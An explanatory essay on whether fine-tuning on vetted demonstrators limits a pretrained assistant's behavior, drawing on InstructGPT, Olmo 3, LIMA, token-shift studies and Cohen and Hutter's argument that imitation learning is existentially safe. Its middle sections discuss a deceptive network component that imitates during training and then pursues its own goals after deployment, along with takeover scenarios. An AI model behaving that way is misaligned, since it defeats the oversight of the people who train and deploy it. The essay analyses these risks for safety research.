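# Whether fine-tuning on vetted demonstrators narrows a pretrained model's behavioral range

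## How is an assistant model made, and who writes its demonstrations?

An assistant model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that a developer has trained to answer requests. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words written by a vast number of unvetted people. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a later and much smaller stage, the same network trains on example responses written by demonstrators, whom the developer picks for competence and trustworthiness.

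Some people argue that such models are safe because their demonstrators were vetted. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate, they reason, and an imitator of trustworthy people will do only what trustworthy people would do. Others argue that the demonstrations set how the model usually behaves, but that it can still draw on everything else it learned from the web. Judging between these views requires knowing how fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities and who the demonstrators are.

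### Pretraining and the base model

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed function, the softmax, turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe the standard loss, cross-entropy, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's weights to reduce the total loss across the whole corpus.

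The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text, regardless of whether the text is true or decent. Predicting a page of abuse well lowers the loss just as predicting a page of medical advice well does.

A few open projects publish their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data along with the models. The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1 percent of it, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, code from GitHub 6.9 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after removing spam, adult sites, repetitive text, duplicates and anything not in English. It then used a classifier to grade these for quality and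 included the best pages up to seven times. The team assessed pages at each step without looking into who wrote them, and with billions of documents it is hard to see how it could have.

Pretraining produces a base model, the network before any tuning. It continues whatever text it is given, including a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built on the base model GPT-3. The paper compares how the two models respond to a prompt that asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more writing assignments in French, which might well come next on a teacher's worksheet. InstructGPT starts telling the story.

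The stages are less distinct now than they were in 2022. After Olmo 3's main pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues ran a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, about 14 percent of which are instruction data or worked reasoning, labeled as synthetic. The base model had therefore already trained on many demonstrations before SFT began. Anyone who compares it with the tuned version to measure the effect of demonstrations will probably underestimate that effect.

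### What one step of fine-tuning does

An SFT example is a pair: a prompt x and a demonstrated response y. The loss is the one from pretraining, with the difference that only the response counts:

`L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)`

Here y_t is the response token at position t, and y_<t is the sequence of response tokens before it. Klypa and Cherednichenko explain that the model receives the prompt as input but is trained to predict only the response. It therefore learns to imitate the demonstrators' answers without being trained to write prompts like the users'.

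As a toy example, suppose that only three tokens could follow some prompt, "Sure", "Sorry" and "Ugh", and that the base model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The demonstrator wrote "Sorry", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. For a softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the demonstrated token, which gives 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a step of size 1 changes the logits by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. The third column below shows the resulting probabilities, and the fourth shows them after a second step.

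| Token | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| "Sorry" (demonstrated) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| "Ugh" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The loss has dropped from 1.20 to 0.57 after one step. The alternatives become less likely, but their probabilities never reach exactly zero, however long training goes on, because a softmax over finite scores can't output zero. Plain SFT also has very little direct effect on behavior that is already rare. The downward push on an alternative's logit equals that alternative's probability, so a response that the model gives one time in a thousand gets a push of only 0.001 per step. It also loses some probability as the demonstrated token's score rises, but that effect fades too once the demonstrated token's probability is close to 1.

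The toy case leaves out that real training changes weights shared by all prompts. A step that makes "Sorry" more likely here will also shift the probabilities on prompts that no demonstrator answered, and the loss does not measure the size or direction of that shift.

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far the tuned model still is from its demonstrators. It measures how badly one probability distribution, q, predicts samples from another, p. The formula is KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical. If the demonstrators write "Sure" and "Sorry" equally often, p = (0.5, 0.5), and the model gives them probabilities q = (0.9, 0.1), then KL(p‖q) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.51 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.37 nats, so the order matters.

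Cross-entropy training minimizes the divergence with the demonstrators as p. This divergence rises sharply when the model misses something the demonstrators do, but only slightly when it adds something they never do. If they always write "Sorry" and the model writes something else one time in a hundred, the divergence is −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

Developers do not always keep the version of a model that best predicts what the demonstrators wrote. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised model on its demonstrations for 16 passes. The model's loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but human ratings of its answers kept rising. OpenAI chose among versions using a score from a model trained to predict human preference, and the version it kept predicted the held-out demonstrations less well than another it could have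 chosen.

### The people behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT is old by now, but its makers described their hiring in unusual detail. OpenAI engaged about 40 contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. Candidates had to get through a screening with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive material in a set of prompts and responses (anything toxic, sexual, violent, political or otherwise likely to stir strong feelings), and OpenAI compared their flags with its researchers' own.
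- They ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers.
- They wrote responses to a small set of delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They stated for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The soft cutoffs were 75 percent agreement on the flags and rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. The final choice was subjective, according to the paper.

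Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22 percent each, and Americans made up 17 percent. OpenAI warned that training a model on the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them did not guarantee that it would match the preferences of any broader group.

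The contractors produced a modest set of demonstrations. The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts, of which the contractors also wrote 11,295 and customers supplied the rest. On the contractors' own prompts, the median demonstration was 18 tokens long, roughly a sentence. Although the screening focused on sensitive material, OpenAI's annotations classed only 0.9 percent of the SFT training prompts as sensitive. If that share holds for the whole set, about a hundred examples showed the model how the contractors handled such requests.

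OpenAI also told the demonstrators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, and reversed the order for the final evaluations. The demonstrations therefore record what screened people wrote under one set of guidelines. They might have written something different on their own.

OpenAI ran a check that bears slightly on how much the screening mattered. It hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test and used none of their work for training. This group preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened contractors did, which is good evidence that the improvement was not specific to one group's taste. It is weaker evidence about the effect of vetting, because the unscreened group only judged outputs, and nobody trained a second model on demonstrations from them.

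### Who writes demonstrations now

In the open pipelines of 2025, the typical demonstrator is another model. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 went through SFT on 2,152,112 prompts, more than twice the 939,000 samples that *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports for its predecessor, OLMo 2. People still write a good share of the prompts, including 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in older data with responses by the newer GPT-4.1. Olmo 3 also has a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with about 2.27 million SFT examples at the smaller of its two sizes. In that version's data, QwQ-32B wrote much of the mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the responses to chat and safety prompts. For some 200,000 examples of using software tools,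 the team had OpenAI's models generate the entire exchange, including the user's requests and the tools' outputs.

Most of the checking was also automatic. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each programming problem, and the team filtered them for correctness with test cases that GPT-4.1 had generated. Small programs verified that responses obeyed formal constraints in the prompt. Other filters removed unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition and mentions of other developers. Another removed examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. That filter only makes sense if a model can pick up a demonstrator's values by training on its answers. People designed the filters, inspected some of the matches by hand, and asked the candidate models a series of informal questions before choosing one.

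SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, illustrates how much more data goes into pretraining than into demonstrations. Hugging Face reports training it on more than 10 trillion tokens from public collections of web documents, scientific articles and code. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, puts the figure at 11.2 trillion and the instruction set at 1.8 billion, or about 6,000 tokens of pretraining for each token of demonstration. Outputs of the model Qwen3-32B filled gaps in the reasoning data. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a far smaller set of 1,000 examples, three quarters of them selected from public forums and how-to pages based on the answers, without screening the writers.

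Commercial developers also hire specialists, such as physicians and programmers, to write and grade responses. They mostly don't disclose how much of their data comes from these specialists, so Olmo 3 may not be typical of the industry.

After SFT, developers usually add preference training, which raises the probability of the better of two responses relative to the worse, and reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's own outputs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

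### What vetting can and cannot test

A screening test measures skill and adherence to guidelines on sample items, and the number of items limits how precisely it can measure even those. A candidate who completes 100 items without a fault could still, at 95 percent confidence, fail up to about 3 percent of items drawn from the same source. OpenAI described its set of sensitive prompts as small, and it required a good average grade, which is a weaker standard than requiring no faults.

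The test offers no such figure for items of a different kind. If a contractor writes superb replies to ten people in distress, that is decent evidence of how she would reply to an eleventh. It is much weaker evidence of what she would do with a stranger's bank password, after eight hours with a skilled liar, or when nobody would ever find out. Employers face the same gap and manage it with references, probation, audits and the law, all of which keep working after hiring. A set of demonstrations has no such safeguards. It contains the responses the contractor wrote to the prompts she got, and her character enters the training data only as far as it shows in those responses.

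When the demonstrator is a model, the tests are even narrower. Passing test cases shows that a program written by QwQ-32B is correct on those cases, but it is no evidence of how QwQ-32B behaves in a negotiation. DeepSeek R1 is itself a tuned model, pretrained on text by unvetted authors. Calling it a trustworthy demonstrator in all circumstances assumes that its own training limited its behavior, and whether this kind of training can do that is the point in dispute.

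## What would it mean for vetted demonstrators to bound a model's behavior?

The argument that vetting makes a model safe has three premises:

1. An accurate imitator rarely does what the people it imitates would rarely do.
2. The people in the vetted pool would not do anything catastrophic.
3. The tuned model accurately imitates that pool in the circumstances that matter.

If all three premises are true, the tuned model is safe to the extent that it is accurate. To check the premises against a concrete case, suppose a man asks an assistant for a letter that will get his grandmother to sign over her house without realizing it, and every demonstrator in the pool would always decline. The same reasoning applies to larger harms.

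The claim about accurate imitators is close to arithmetic. Say that on this prompt the model's probability for any event differs from the pool's by at most δ. (Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance.) Then:

`P_model(letter) ≤ P_pool(letter) + δ`

The pool never writes the letter, so if δ is 0.001, the model writes it for at most one request in a thousand on average. This bound holds regardless of how the model works internally.

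However, the model has to be accurate on this particular prompt, and developers usually measure accuracy as an average over many prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 asks for such a letter, and that the model writes it 99 times out of 100 but matches the pool perfectly everywhere else. The KL divergence on those prompts is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. Averaged over all prompts, it is only about 0.0005 nats, too small for anyone to notice. This is why the third premise needs the words "the circumstances that matter".

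Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of a forbidden act at each step has a 63 percent chance of committing at least one in a thousand independent steps. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) therefore sets a goal for the whole course of events, which should unfold much as it would have if the demonstrator had been acting all along. The paper proves a guarantee of this form for a learner that trains only on its demonstrator.

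The premise about the pool's conduct has to be true of every member. If one of 40 contractors would write the letter, a model that imitates the pool perfectly will write it one time in 40.

### Cohen and Hutter's version

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) use this reasoning to argue that an advanced supervised learner trained to imitate humans would very likely not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few who did would accept extinction. A system that did both would imitate humans badly and be easy to tell apart from them, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise should justify every step.

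Most of the paper rebuts six arguments to the contrary. Several describe how training for imitation might produce something other than an imitator. David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn something close to the process behind them, including planning, but probably not exactly that process. For instance, a person might plan over a limited period while the model learns to plan without that limit, which could be dangerous. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, and noted that errors in imitation might be harmless. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all of its training data. In their view, a model that acted like a person in most contexts and like an optimal planner in a few would be oddly cumbersome, and no human data show anyone taking over the world just to be sure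 of finishing a task.

Another argument concerns deception. A component of the network with its own goals might imitate well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue those goals after deployment. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a component could protect itself. Its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating, and they write that "A rock could do that." Further training would therefore repurpose or degrade the component. They compare it to a network trained to identify the subjects of images and the artists of audio clips, which will get worse at recognizing artists if only the image training continues. They say the argument that the component would disappear is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

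Two arguments that they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, start from the idea that good prediction requires goal-directed thinking somewhere inside the predictor. They reply that this thinking has only ever affected the predictor's own computation, and that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. They also reject a scenario from the researcher Paul Christiano, in which the predictor comes to suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere are supplying its data, arguing that a simpler explanation would fit the same data.

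Gwern Branwen, an essayist, imagined an imitator of human text that comes to treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the continuation would describe a takeover without containing a workable plan. This reply depends on what authors are able to do. It would not help the grandmother, because a novelist who can't take over the world can still write a very usable letter for a swindler in a novel.

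The paper does not discuss pretraining, fine-tuning or a vetted pool. Its learner has a single dataset "generated by humans", so it is meant to imitate the same people who produced its training data. This makes accurate imitation much easier to expect from that learner than from an assistant, which learns from a very large group of people but is supposed to resemble a small one.

Vetting may not matter much for human extinction. People wrote most of the pretraining text too, and none of them had taken over the world, so Cohen and Hutter's reasoning would cover the base model about as well as the tuned one. Vetting matters more for lesser harms, because some people have committed them. For example, people have written letters to cheat the elderly, and some of those letters are presumably on the web. The argument must then rely on the vetted demonstrators never writing such letters, and on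 the tuned model imitating those demonstrators and nobody else.

The paper's conclusion also excludes agents trained with RL to plan over the long term, which Cohen and Hutter consider a real danger. Yet *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as RL agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive model. Applying the imitation argument to a current assistant therefore needs further justification, even if its demonstrations worked perfectly.

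### Objections from the Effective Altruism Forum

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over the paper the year before it was published, when Grilo (2024) posted a link to it there. Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but found the argument weak. He thought no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to, so the fact that none has is no evidence of what people would do if they could. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people wanted to acquire $10 trillion without broad consent, if they could actually get and spend it. Grilo answered that most people stop taking risks for more wealth long before that point, and that a good imitator would do the same.

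Barnett's objection is about human motives, but it also weakens the imitation premise. No demonstrator has ever answered a prompt from a position of enormous power, so the model has no demonstration to match, and its behavior there depends on how it generalizes. Saying that the model "imitates the pool" then means that it does what the demonstrators would have done, which no one can check against a record.

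In the same discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Geoffrey Miller objected that whether imitation is safe depends on who is being imitated. Some religious extremists, racists and radical environmentalists want mass death or even human extinction, he wrote, and a good imitation of them would be dangerous. The obvious reply is to vet the demonstrators, but Grilo replied instead that the leading models seem to imitate most humans, and that most humans don't want to cause extinction. He added that terrorist groups could not afford to train a leading model.

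Grilo's answer replaces the vetted pool with humanity at large as the target. It also overlooks the minority, since an accurate imitator of a population imitates its rarer members roughly as often as they appear in the data. Extremists can influence a model without training one themselves, because they publish on the web, and a developer's filters would have to catch everything they wrote to keep it all out of pretraining.

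### Whom does the tuned model imitate?

Demonstrations are a tiny share of an assistant's training data, about one token in 6,000 for SmolLM3. A model trained mostly on other people's text can still learn to imitate the pool of demonstrators, because demonstrations come late in training and the fine-tuning loss depends only on them. But the model has had a great deal of practice predicting other people, and defenders of the argument need some reason to think that this practice no longer affects its behavior.

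According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a fine-tuned model may still be the pretrained predictor, conditioned on some fact about the text, such as that a helpful expert is writing it. Or it may have become a system that uses the predictor's capabilities but is no longer well described as a predictor. The paper guesses that fine-tuning mostly targets capabilities the model already has, since developers then used the vast majority of their computing power for pretraining. It leaves open when RL from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences among its outputs, amounts to conditioning and when it does something more complicated.

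If the tuned model is a conditioned predictor, it imitates whatever kind of author the base model predicts would have written the demonstrations, which may differ from the vetted demonstrators who actually wrote them. As a toy example, suppose the base model's predictions are a mixture of two kinds of author, scrupulous and obliging, weighted 3 to 1. Both give the same good answers to ordinary questions, but when asked for the letter to the grandmother, a scrupulous author always declines and an obliging author always writes it.

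Now a developer adds demonstrations of good answers to ordinary questions. Both kinds of author are equally likely to write each one, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights at 3 to 1 however many the developer adds. The model still writes the letter a quarter of the time when asked. A single demonstration of declining such a request would have ruled out the obliging author. Gradient descent is not exact Bayesian updating, and because the model uses the same parameters for different prompts, tuning on ordinary questions could shift the balance in either direction. Still, adding more demonstrations is not enough unless some of them are ones that a less scrupulous author would not have written.

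If the tuned model is no longer a predictor, an argument about accurate imitation barely applies to it until someone measures how closely its behavior matches that of the vetted demonstrators.

One of Cohen and Hutter's replies was that a model that acts human in most contexts and differently in a few is cumbersome. This is a good reason to expect consistency from a learner with one dataset, but a weaker one when pretraining has already taught the model how authors other than the demonstrators write. Keeping the ability to imitate those authors on unusual prompts may then require less change to the weights than removing it.

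Their other reply is that an ability degrades once training on it stops. If this held for fine-tuning, it would greatly help the safety argument, because the model would gradually lose its ability to imitate the swindlers in its pretraining data. But fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, and it puts very little direct pressure on responses that are already rare. We would need experiments to find out how much of the old behavior fades.

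### Four senses of behavioral range

People who disagree about whether demonstrations narrow a model's range often mean different things by "range". The word has at least four senses, and the letter can be inside the range in one sense and outside it in another.

| Sense | What it covers | When the letter is in range |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | Every response with a probability above zero | The model could ever write it |
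| Ordinary outputs | Responses that the model gives above a stated rate to the kinds of prompt the demonstrators answered | The man asks plainly and gets it more often than that rate |
| Outputs on unfamiliar prompts | Responses to prompts unlike those the demonstrators answered | Some unusual wording, language or situation produces it |
| Recoverable behaviors | What the model does after slight further training | A few new examples are enough to make the model write it |

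For ordinary outputs, the developer chooses what rate to allow, and that choice determines how much testing a claim requires. Suppose the developer wants the model to write the letter for fewer than one in 100,000 plain requests. Showing this with 95 percent confidence requires about 300,000 independent tests in which the model never writes the letter.

Whether a prompt is unfamiliar depends on the demonstrations. The man might ask in a language that none of the demonstrators spoke, or ask for a scene in a play where a nephew reads the letter aloud. Or he might ask for nothing, and the assistant might find an unsigned deed while managing the family's paperwork. We assume the demonstrators would decline in these cases too, but the model has no demonstration of anyone doing so.

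Calling further training "slight" requires a comparison. Almost any capable model could learn to write swindling letters from enough examples, so success in training a model to write them does not show that the behavior was already in its range. A better test is to compare how many examples the tuned model needs with how many a similar model needs if it never saw such letters. If the tuned model needs 50 and the other needs 5,000, the behavior was already easy to bring out in the tuned model.

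The pool of demonstrators is a *bound*, in a given sense of the model's range, if what its members would never do falls outside that range or occurs below a stated rate. The pool sets a *default* if the model acts like its members in ordinary circumstances but can still behave in other ways. The same pool can do both. If a model declines to write the letter 300,000 times in a row and then writes it for the play, the demonstrators bound its ordinary outputs but set only a default for its behavior as a whole.

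The bound the safety argument requires depends on what access people have to the model. If users can only send prompts to a developer's service, the bound needs to cover ordinary outputs and outputs on unfamiliar prompts. If the developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, the bound also needs to cover recoverable behaviors, because other people can then supply the extra examples needed to recover them.

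Behavior can fall outside the demonstrators' range because they are unwilling or because they are unable. Every demonstrator could write the letter to the grandmother, but each declines to. A proof might be beyond all of them, but finding it would not make a model less trustworthy. The distinction Barnett insisted on between ability and desire applies here too. A model might share its demonstrators' motives and still be dangerous if it could do far more than they can, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns of AI systems that combine human-like drives with superhuman capabilities. Whether the demonstrators' skill limits the model's skill requires separate evidence.

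### Possible outputs

The question of possible outputs can be settled without an experiment. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. A product of positive numbers is positive. Every response of a length the model can produce, the letter included, was therefore possible before tuning and is still possible afterward. (Computers round extremely small numbers to zero, which is an exception of a kind, but no developer relies on it for safety.)

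A sequence can be possible but too unlikely to appear in practice. If each of five tokens has a probability of one in a million, the whole sequence has a probability of 10^−30, and a service that gave a billion responses a day would produce it about once every 10^21 days. If "within the model's range" meant only "possible", training could never narrow the range, and the term would be useless for judging safety.

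Some forbidden responses can be more probable than this, though, because the tokens of a response depend on one another. Suppose the letter's first token has a probability of one in a million, and each of the next four has a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. The probability of all five is 6.6 × 10^−7, or about one response in 1.5 million, which a large service could produce. The longer the letter, the less probable its exact wording, but many wordings would serve the man's purpose equally well, so the relevant figure is the sum of their probabilities.

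To remove outputs altogether, the developer has to change how they sample from the model. One common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 1. In the earlier example of three tokens, the base model gave "Sure" 0.5, "Sorry" 0.3 and "Ugh" 0.2. With p set to 0.85, all three survive, because the top two add up to only 0.8. After two steps of tuning on "Sorry", the probabilities were about 0.72 for "Sorry", 0.18 for "Sure" and 0.11 for "Ugh". The top two now add up to more than 0.85, so "Ugh" has a probability of exactly zero, and the sampler picks "Sorry" 80 percent of the time and "Sure" 20 percent.

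Tuning combined with a cutoff can remove an output that tuning alone could not. But the sampler applies the cutoff separately at each position, using the probabilities for that prompt. If a different prompt makes "Ugh" the most likely next token, the sampler will keep it. The cutoff also ignores harm, so it removes unlikely kind remarks as readily as unlikely insults. Anyone who has the weights can turn it off, because it is a setting in the software around the model.

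## How much of the tuned model's behavior was already in the pretrained model?

Tuning might teach a model new behavior, or it might only select among behaviors the model learned in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues took the second view when they introduced LIMA, a model they tuned on 1,000 examples. Under their *superficial alignment hypothesis*, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They inferred that if alignment is mostly about style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

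If this hypothesis is right, the vetted demonstrators contribute a manner of answering, and nearly everything else the assistant can do comes from unvetted authors. The demonstrators could still bound the model's behavior, because a bound depends on which behaviors tuning makes inaccessible, not on where behavior comes from.

### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They tuned it on the 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, using the ordinary SFT loss and no preference training or RL. They ran 15 passes over the data and picked a version by hand from between the fifth and the tenth because, as OpenAI had also found with InstructGPT, the version that best predicted held-out text did not give the best answers.

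"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compared LIMA, a pretrained model tuned on 1,000 examples, with five other assistants on 300 new prompts. Crowd workers who saw pairs of responses preferred LIMA's to GPT-4's, or found neither significantly better, in 43 percent of cases. The figure was 46 percent against Claude, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. The rival responses date from April 2023, so the percentages are of historical interest now, but people were surprised that a model tuned on so few examples did this well.

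The team also graded 50 responses itself. Half were excellent, and 12 percent failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts whose format resembled nothing in the training set, 45 percent of responses were excellent and 20 percent failed. Twenty prompts are too few to show that the failure rates differ, but the excellent responses show that LIMA had not just memorized a few formats.

LIMA did worse on harmful requests. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the team answered these with full or partial refusals and an explanation. LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but gave unsafe responses more often when the malicious intent was implicit. With only ten malicious prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for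 the rate of safe responses to them is about 26 to 88 percent.

The LIMA study did not include a model tuned without the demonstrators' 13 refusals, so it can't show what they contributed. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result from tuning Llama-2, the successor to LIMA's base model, on LIMA's carefully chosen examples. The version with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 66 percent of the questions in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, before tuning and 84 percent after. At 13 billion parameters, the rate rose from 80 to 82 percent. A base model often fails to answer a question at all, so the likely explanation is that the examples taught the model to answer, and that 13 refusals were too few to teach it when not to.

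A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *MetaAI*, objected to how Zhou and colleagues had evaluated LIMA. LIMA's 43 percent against GPT-4 combined 18 percent wins and 25 percent ties, and GPT-4 won the other 57 percent. The post estimated that LIMA would have won 29 percent of the time if ties weren't allowed, though simply dropping the ties gives 24 percent. The team also ran no standard benchmarks. It gave its 30 sensitive prompts only to LIMA, so nobody can tell whether the 80 percent reflects a fairly safe model or fairly easy prompts. One commenter thought the criticism overstated, since benchmark questions often leak into training data and GPT-4 was the hardest rival available.

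The post also gave a theoretical reason to doubt that a few examples could be enough. The authors a base model has learned to predict include harmful people who cooperate until the time comes to defect. The tuning examples can't rule out such people, just as ordinary demonstrations could not rule out the obliging author in the earlier toy example. A commenter replied that eliminating harmful responses was never part of the hypothesis. The post's author answered that the objection was to the corollary, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not defined "sufficiently" tuned.

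The commenter had a point. The argument relies on something close to the hypothesis, because the model can still imitate harmful authors after tuning only if tuning leaves most of what it learned in place. Another commenter noted that "99.7 percent aligned" might mean that 99.7 percent of responses are good, or that we can be 99.7 percent confident that no input will produce a bad one. LIMA reports the first kind of figure, but the safety argument needs something closer to the second.

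### Counting the tokens that change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models one token at a time. Their method has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a prompt, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the prompt and the part of the tuned model's answer that comes before that position, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
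3. The researchers sort the base model's tokens by probability and look up the token that the tuned model chose. Its place in the list is its *base rank*.

Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base model ranks the tuned model's chosen token first, marginal if it ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower. For Llama-2 and its chat version, over 1,000 prompts, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, and 92.2 percent were either unshifted or marginal. Across three pairs of models of about this size, two of them tuned with SFT alone, they found that 5 to 7 percent of positions were shifted.

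The shifted tokens were mostly openings, connectives and safety language, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". Tokens that carried information were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the smallest breed of dog, the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's for "Chihuahua" and for most details of weight and length. The models differed most at the start of an answer. After the first five tokens or so, the average base rank was below 5, and near the end of long answers the base model often gave the tuned model's token a probability close to 1.

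Lin and colleagues read this as strong support for the hypothesis. However, the base model always predicts from what the tuned model has already written. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", a helpful reply is the obvious continuation, so the base model's agreement from then on does not show that it would have started a helpful reply by itself.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, provide some evidence that the few shifted tokens matter as much as Lin and colleagues supposed. They found that base models tend to be unsure at the positions where tuning changes the choice. The base model's top probability was below 0.5 at over 80 percent of those positions, but at only 11 percent of all positions. They then had a large base model write answers, with a much smaller tuned model supplying a word whenever the base model's top probability fell below a cutoff. This replaced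 about a tenth of the tokens. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the largest Llama-2 base model scored 33.8 percent, the small tuned model 42.5 percent, and the two together 57.9 percent, slightly more than the large model's own tuned version (56.7). With Google's Gemma-2 models, the combination scored 70.3 percent and the large tuned model 74.4.

Training by RL seems to leave a similar pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined only positions where a base model and its RL-tuned version clearly disagree. Even there, over 80 percent of the tuned model's top tokens were among the base model's top three under one training recipe, and over 90 percent under another. With one setting of the training procedure, though, agreement with the base model fell among lower-ranked tokens, where any rare behavior would be.

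Changing a small share of tokens can reverse what a model does. Suppose a man asks for a letter to his grandmother. The base model would begin with "Dear" and write the letter, but the tuned model writes a 40-token refusal that begins with "Sorry". Given "Sorry", the base model might well predict the other 39 tokens. Lin and colleagues' method, which counts the tokens where the two models' predictions differ, would then count only one shifted token in 40, or 2.5 percent, even though one model writes the letter and the other refuses. They group refusals with greetings as matters of style, but refusals are central to judging whether an assistant is safe.

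The method also compares the models in only one direction. It takes the tuned model's choices and finds that the base model already ranked them highly. To learn what tuning removed, one would take text that the base model writes but the demonstrators never would, such as the letter, and check how low the tuned model ranks that text's tokens. High overlap in the first test is compatible with any result in the second, because the first test uses only the tuned model's most probable token.

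### A prompt in place of tuning

If tuning mostly selects a style, a prompt should be able to do the same. Lin and colleagues tested this without changing the base model's weights. They put URIAL, a fixed text of 1,011 tokens, in front of every user's question. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three sample exchanges. In one, someone asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant responds with sympathy, ethical objections and more constructive suggestions.

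Other language models then graded, on a scale of 1 to 5, the answers to 800 ordinary prompts and 200 designed to provoke harmful output. The largest Llama-2 base model averaged 3.33 with a simple template and no examples, and 4.74 with URIAL. Meta's chat version of that model, trained with both SFT and RL, averaged 4.67. The Mistral-7B base model with URIAL also scored higher than its tuned version (4.63 against 4.44), but the smallest Llama-2 base model with URIAL scored slightly lower than its tuned version (4.33 against 4.47).

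Later results were less favorable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) uses MT-Bench, a set of questions in eight categories that include coding and mathematics, to compare URIAL with tuning, and finds that tuning almost always scores higher. The few exceptions involve particular base models. The two given as examples, Mistral-7B and the largest Llama-2, are the ones on which Lin and colleagues had reported that URIAL did better than tuning. Lin and colleagues had also said that tuning might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and work with software tools.

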